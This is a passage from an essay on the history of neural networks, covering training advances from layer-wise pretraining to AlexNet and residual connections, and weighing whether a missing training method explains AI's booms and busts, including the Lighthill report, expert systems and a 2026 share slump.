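| All the modern methods, 50,000 training images | not stated | 1.25% |

Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. Dropout switches off a random quarter of the units in one layer at each step, so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. A rectified unit outputs its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With only 2,007 test digits, these errors can vary by about 0.4 points by chance, so the first change made no measurable difference.

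Modern methods alone cut the error by about 60 per cent, and seven times as much data cut it by a third, but in 1989 both improvements would have required a faster computer. The larger data set needed about 30 times as many presentations as the original training run, which would have taken three months on the Sun workstation. The modern methods needed nearly four times as much training as the original run, or almost 12 days.

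Faster training also lets researchers test more ideas, which the table doesn't show. Karpathy could test an idea in a minute or two, and he rejected several that didn't work. Twenty experiments at the original speed would have taken two months. Many modern methods are simple enough that someone could have thought of them in 1989, but researchers learned which ones were worth keeping by trying a great many.

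The gains would probably have been smaller on the real zip codes. LeCun and colleagues estimated that errors in splitting the zip codes into digits had made about 2 per cent of the test digits unrecognisable or apparently mislabelled, and Le Cun, Boser and colleagues also warned of ambiguous examples in both the training and the test set. An error of 1.59 per cent on those digits would have been below the human error rate. Karpathy's cleaner digits make the modern methods look a little better, but they can't explain the fall from 4.09 to 1.59 per cent, since both figures come from the same kind of digits.

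After these changes he ran out of easy improvements. To go further he would have needed a larger network, and in 1989 that would have meant a larger computer.

### Layer by layer

The recovery began when Hinton went back to an old idea of his, the Boltzmann machine, and removed the connections among its hidden units. Given an image, the hidden units no longer influence one another, so a program can set them all in one step instead of waiting for the network to settle. He also found that a rough estimate after a single round of sampling was good enough for learning.

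Hinton and his colleagues used these machines to build a deep network one layer at a time:

1. Train one layer of hidden units to model the images, without using any labels.
2. Treat the outputs of those units as new data, and train a second layer on them.
3. Repeat for as many layers as needed.
4. Add the labels and adjust the whole network, for example by backpropagation.

In the last step, the error signal still shrinks as it passes back through the network, but the lower layers already detect useful features and need only small corrections. The method was working by about 2005, according to KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), a report of an interview with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh reported an error rate of 1.25 per cent on MNIST, without building in any knowledge of images. The comparable figures were 1.4 per cent for an SVM and about 1.5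 per cent for a network trained only with backpropagation. These small differences on a small data set persuaded some people that deep networks were trainable, but not most researchers in computer vision or speech recognition.

### Better units, better starting weights

In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio studied what went wrong when backpropagation trained a deep network from random starting weights, and part of the trouble was the size of those weights. If a unit feeds 100 units in the next layer through random weights of typical size 0.1, half of them negative, the 100 contributions to its error signal partly cancel. Their sum is typically about as large as one of the incoming signals (√100 × 0.1 = 1). With weights of typical size 0.01, the signal would shrink tenfold at every layer, before the slopes shrank it further. Glorot and Bengio recommended a typical size of about 1/√n, where n is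 the average number of units in the two layers that the weights connect.

The remaining problem was the units' slopes. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 whenever it is on, so the error signal passes back through it at full strength. In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported that deep networks of rectified units could do as well without layer-by-layer pretraining as with it, if they had enough labelled data. Fukushima had used rectified units in 1969, and Werbos had proposed similar units soon afterwards.

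LeCun's group had already done some of this. The units in its 1989 network had an output curve that ran from −1 to 1 with a slope of up to 1, four times the sigmoid's maximum. The group also set each unit's starting weights according to its number of inputs. This may be why the group could train four layers of weights when others had trouble with three.

In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland showed that, with enough computing power, plain backpropagation could train a deep network. Their network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and it used no pretraining, convolution or rectified units. They trained it on a constant supply of distorted digits, using a graphics processor, a chip built for video games that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Its error on MNIST was 0.35 per cent, lower than the best SVM's. A weakened error signal can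 still train the lower layers if there are enough training steps.

### ImageNet

Computer vision researchers were still unimpressed by neural networks in 2011, when a conference rejected one of LeCun's papers. By his account, the reviewers did not know what convolutional networks were and objected that nobody could understand what a learned system was doing inside. Many of them had built careers on designing features by hand. At an MIT workshop that year, LeCun told such researchers that they would all be using learned features within five years. He later said it took only three.

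The change came with the ImageNet competition of 2012, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. The right answer was not among its five best guesses in 15.3 per cent of cases, against 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. The network had eight layers of weights and rectified units, and it trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for gamers. It had about 6,000 times as many weights and 165 times as many training images as the zip-code network. Hinton said senior vision researchers switched to neural networks "more like overnight".

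AlexNet did not use layer-by-layer pretraining, the idea that had revived the field. Its designers said they had left it out for simplicity and expected that it would have helped. Within a few years hardly anyone used it where labelled data were plentiful, and most later work did not need it. Today's language models are also pretrained, but by a different method that trains all the layers together to predict the next piece of text.

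The fixes for the error signal lasted longer. In 2015 Schmidhuber's group and a team at Microsoft separately trained networks of more than a hundred layers by letting each layer add its result to its input, much as an LSTM adds to its memory. Some of the error signal can then travel back to the first layer without passing through any weights or slopes. The largest models still use these connections, usually with smoothed versions of the rectified unit, and backpropagation still trains the leading models of 2026.

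## Does the lack of a training method explain the field's booms and busts?

A common explanation for AI's booms and busts is that researchers promise machines that nobody knows how to train, then sponsors and researchers leave when the machines fail to appear. On this account, the few who stay are scattered, so when one of them finds the missing training method, hardly anyone hears about it, and the recovery comes years later than it could have.

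If the lack of a training method explains the busts, a bust should begin when a field reaches the limit of what it can train, hurt only the people who face that limit, and end soon after a way past it becomes widely known. Because trained networks now translate, transcribe speech and read handwriting, it is easy in hindsight to blame nearly any earlier failure in AI on the lack of them. A fairer test is whether a training method would have rescued the field at the time, with the computers and data people then had.

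### Two declines in neural networks

Of the field's booms and busts, the collapse of 1965 to 1971 is the one that the lack of a training method explains best. Widrow and the SRI group left the field after failing to train a second layer, and by the time Amari and Saito trained one, the American groups that could have used the result had gone. The missing method would have worked on the computers of the time, at least for small problems.

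The lack of a training method explains the recovery less well, because Hopfield's network, which had no hidden units, was already drawing newcomers to the field before backpropagation made the boom much bigger.

The collapse was also confined to neural networks. According to the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The growth of symbolic AI is consistent with the training-method explanation, because symbolic researchers did not need to train hidden layers. It also means that "AI winter" is a poor name for what happened to Rosenblatt and Widrow.

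The lack of a training method does not explain the decline of the 1990s, because backpropagation was already in textbooks. The lack of a way to train *deep* networks does not explain it well either. Shallow networks lost to support vector machines mainly on convenience and theory, and plain backpropagation did train a deep network once Cireșan's group had a fast enough computer. The explanation covers the 1990s only if "training method" also includes the data and the machines, which makes the term broad enough to cover almost anything a field could lack.

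### The Lighthill report

Symbolic AI had its own setbacks. The best known began in September 1971, when Brian Flowers, who chaired Britain's Science Research Council, wrote to James Lighthill about reviewing the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids and an outsider to AI. His report, for which he charged the council for 39 days' work, is dated July 1972. The council published it early in 1973 with several replies.

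The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI into three parts: advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that Lighthill called Building Robots. He found respectable progress in the first two and very little in the third, which included most of what symbolic researchers considered the core of their subject. Neural networks came under models of the nervous system. Lighthill accepted that theoretical work on networks for tasks such as associative recall might have a real role, provided the theorists mastered the experimental facts. His report was therefore more favorable to neural networks than to the symbolic approach that had displaced them.

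He blamed the disappointments above all on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans, and a program that checks a million a second needs nearly three hours to try them all. Trying every 20-step plan would take about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

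This is a search problem, and training hidden units would not have solved it in 1973. Programs now use trained networks to pick out promising moves, but that takes far more computing than anyone had then.

On another task, though, a training method could have filled the gap Lighthill described. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". Sixteen years later LeCun's group used backpropagation to recognise handwritten zip codes. Their network had about 65,000 connections and processed about 168,000 images during training, which took some 33 billion multiply-adds. That arithmetic would have taken a 7090 about two weeks, and the fastest computers of 1973 a few hours. Although someone would still have had to collect and scan thousands of digits, and LeCun's group arrived at its design only after a good deal of experiment, the computers were not the obstacle.

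The council's reasons for commissioning the report had little to do with either kind of technical limit. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) traces the commission to a feud at Britain's leading AI centre, which Donald Michie ran at Edinburgh with the psychologist Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Hinton's future supervisor. Michie wanted to build intelligent robots, and the three disagreed about what AI was for. Gregory resigned in 1970, and the council heard about the quarrel. Edinburgh was also pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC-10.

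Haigh goes further and writes that the review's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar, who worked from Lighthill's papers for *What is science for?* (2020), found that the council steered Lighthill at the start of what looked like an independent review. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer". Agar also points to Lighthill's lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. In 1982 Lighthill told the council's successor that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines.

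Accounts differ on how much damage the report did. Howe, who worked at Edinburgh throughout, describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted a decade. Bundy, who arrived there in 1971, goes further in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), blaming Lighthill's report for drastic cuts across the world. Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial laboratory could have had such an effect, and the evidence from America supports him. In May 1973 Nilsson and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers, apparently to protest. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* rejected Lighthill's three categories altogether.

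In 1966 a US government committee judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and agencies stopped supporting it after spending about $20 million. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) adds that Shakey lost its military funding in the early 1970s and that DARPA abruptly stopped a speech recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon, reportedly worth $3 million a year. But accounts of the speech programme conflict. It began in 1971 as a five-year project, and its teams demonstrated their systems in 1976, so DARPA may only have refused to extend it. Congress was also demanding that all defence research have military relevance, which probably ended Rosenblatt's contract.

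Research continued even in Britain. Edinburgh reorganised its AI groups into a single department in 1974, started teaching undergraduates and produced an influential version of the programming language Prolog. But the department had only four academic staff when the government launched the £350 million Alvey programme in 1983, and it grew to 15 within a few years. Funding returned because expert systems were starting to sell and Japan had announced an ambitious computing project, not because of a new training method.

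### Expert systems and LISP machines

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. The showpiece, XCON, started with 480 rules and worked out the parts needed for each customer's order at the computer maker DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI. DARPA had launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, promising Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles, and had put about $100 million into it by 1985.

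Some insiders feared trouble. At a 1984 conference panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", the Yale researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles and start-ups failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. He thought it unlikely, but most of it happened within five years.

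The first setback was commercial. Several companies, two of them MIT spinoffs, sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run LISP. In 1987 ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun became fast enough to run LISP for much less money, and a market worth about half a billion dollars collapsed in roughly a year. At the end of 1987 DARPA ended its autonomous land vehicle project.

The expert systems lasted a little longer. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh attributes their decline mainly to the cost of upkeep. Companies that had bought software to automate expertise found they had to hire new experts to maintain it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own systems. He compares them with relational databases, which went from bold ideas to university prototypes to start-ups at about the same time. Databases became standard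 in almost every large company, and customers could keep them running without a team of scarce specialists.

The lack of a training method explains none of this directly, because backpropagation reached the public just as the bust began. Neural networks and symbolic AI moved in opposite directions:

| Year | Symbolic AI | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | The LISP machine market collapses and DARPA drops its vehicle | 1,500 to 2,000 people attend the San Diego conference |
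| 1988 | DARPA stops new AI spending under Strategic Computing | DARPA approves $33 million |
| 1989 | DEC has 59 people maintaining its expert systems | The new neural network society reaches 3,500 members |

The lack of a training method is indirectly connected to the booms and busts. Engineers who built expert systems such as XCON had to interview specialists, write down their rules and revise them by hand whenever the products changed. A program that learned from examples would have avoided much of that work. One of the four neural networks in regular use when DARPA surveyed the field judged loan risk, a typical expert-system job. But a network of 1989 could not have replaced XCON. If it chose each part correctly 98 per cent of the time, an order with 100 parts would come out entirely right only 13 per cent of the time.

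### What counts of papers can show

Memoirs and institutional histories tend to describe the best-known laboratories, so a count of papers is useful. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for terms typical of each approach and found 106,278 connectionist papers and 65,522 symbolic ones. *Neurons spike back*, the English version of their study, compares the number of works cited by each group over time. The symbolic group leads from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and the connectionist group clearly leads again from the mid-1990s.

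The first date agrees with the departures of Widrow and the SRI group, and is another sign that the decline began before *Perceptrons*. The second date is surprising, because in the late 1990s Bengio's students were afraid to submit papers on neural networks.

Part of the answer is that the study plots the ratio of neural network citations to symbolic ones. If neural network citations fell by a third while symbolic citations fell by two thirds, the ratio would double during a slump. Cardon and colleagues divided both counts by the total number of publications in the database, but that adjustment cancels out in the ratio. The database also covers far more than AI, and many users of neural networks were engineers who never submitted a paper to NIPS.

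The method may also favour neural networks. The timeline starts in 1935, before either approach existed, so it seems to place each work by when it appeared, not by when others cited it. Cardon and colleagues ran their search in February 2018, after the success of deep learning, so the 1997 paper on LSTM, which became famous much later, would raise the connectionist score for 1997. The search terms are also imperfect, since they include "perceptron" but not "Adaline", and the symbolic list includes "minimax", also a term in statistics, and "lisp", also a speech impediment.

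Haigh used a cruder measure, the frequency of phrases in a large collection of English books. "Artificial intelligence" became more common through the 1970s, peaked in the late 1980s and by 2010 had fallen to less than a third of its peak. "Expert systems" fell faster. Phrase frequency measures what people called their work better than how much of it they did, since many researchers switched to names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". The collection also covers only English, and in South Korea AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

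Counts like these can show when a change happened and which approach gained on the other, but not why. A researcher's departure affects the counts in the same way whether they gave up because a network would not train, lost a grant, or followed the fashion.

### Hardware and data

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers a different explanation for the long neglect of neural networks, arguing that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, whatever their merits. An ordinary processor fetches numbers through a single channel to memory, so it spends much of its time waiting when multiplying large tables of weights. Graphics processors are far better suited to this work. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics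 processors.

For large networks she is clearly right. AlexNet needed about 0.7 billion multiply-adds to process one photograph and about three times that to learn from it. Its training took 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs. A 7090 would have needed about 300,000 years to do this. At the speed of LeCun's zip-code run on a Sun workstation in 1989, it would have taken about 60,000 years.

The hardware argument fails for small networks. Training a network on exclusive-or would have taken two seconds of arithmetic on an IBM 7090, but nobody did it. Hooker's statement that ordinary processors could not train networks with several layers is also too strong, because LeCun's zip-code network had four layers of weights and trained in three days. She also argues that LISP and Prolog suited symbolic AI and made neural networks cumbersome to program. That was probably true of big projects, but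 Hinton wrote his first backpropagation program in LISP over a weekend.

LISP machines are an awkward case for Hooker's hardware lottery argument. Companies were building computers specially for symbolic AI, but this did not save it in 1987, when cheap general-purpose machines caught up. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. We can estimate that for a particular network, as above, but not for a whole field.

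Data was scarce for as long as computing power was, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers could not have collected AlexNet's training photographs in 1990, before people had put billions of pictures on the web. But Cireșan's group needed no new handwriting samples to improve the recognition of handwritten digits, so computing power seems to have mattered more for that task.

### Promises, sponsors and settled opinions

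Overselling came before every bust, but it seems to have made the failures more damaging rather than caused them. In 1972 "able and respected scientists" wrote to Lighthill predicting machines with all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s. The roboticist Hans Moravec later said that researchers felt each new proposal to DARPA could not promise less than the last, so they promised more. But overselling also came before successes. Haigh notes that computer scientists made equally optimistic predictions about graphics and databases, and eventually exceeded them. Symbolic researchers of the 1960s exaggerated as freely as Rosenblatt did and kept their funding.

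The small number of sponsors explains how quickly the cuts came. ARPA dominated American AI funding, and in Britain nearly all AI research depended on one council. When the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, he dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and could cut their funding almost by himself. But the private market for expert systems also shrank, and he could not have closed that market, because it had hundreds of corporate customers.

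Settled opinion helps explain why recoveries took so long. Olazaran describes what researchers believed as the perceptron dispute closed, and Haigh describes what they taught. The leading AI textbook of the 1970s and 1980s, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned connectionist work. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed attempts to learn from random networks in two sentences, saying that "none of them have met with any degree of success". Rumelhart had worked out backpropagation the year before. A student who learned AI from these books would have had no reason to look for a training method or to recognise one.

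This cannot explain why the first groups gave up, since they left before opinion had settled. A bust can also weaken settled opinion. According to its summary in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh's article on the years after 1990 argues that lost faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. The slump in symbolic AI may therefore have helped neural networks, although it hurt the reputation of AI as a whole.

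### The share slump of 2026

In late 2026 people are again talking about a bust. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Xinhua reported another drop on 4 December, to 24,187.

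None of these worries is about a technical obstacle. In the same month, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case the company's own code. The research group METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from data and computing, would have suggested a slowdown.

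A financial slump and a research stall can therefore happen separately. In the 1960s Widrow's group stalled without any market crash, and in 1987 investors lost money on LISP machines while neural network research was growing fast. The 1987 precedent is only partly reassuring, because the research that grew then needed little more than salaries and ordinary computers. Training a leading model now takes huge data centres, so a long shortage of money could slow research even if nobody had run into a technical limit. That would reverse the order in the popular explanation, in which research stalls first and the money leaves afterwards.

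One warning, in *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), does rest on a technical argument. The paper applies Hooker's idea to the chips that companies now design around the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its example of an approach that could lose out is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. If transformers stopped improving, researchers would have to test alternatives on chips designed for transformers. The pretraining figures show no sign yet that transformers have stopped improving.
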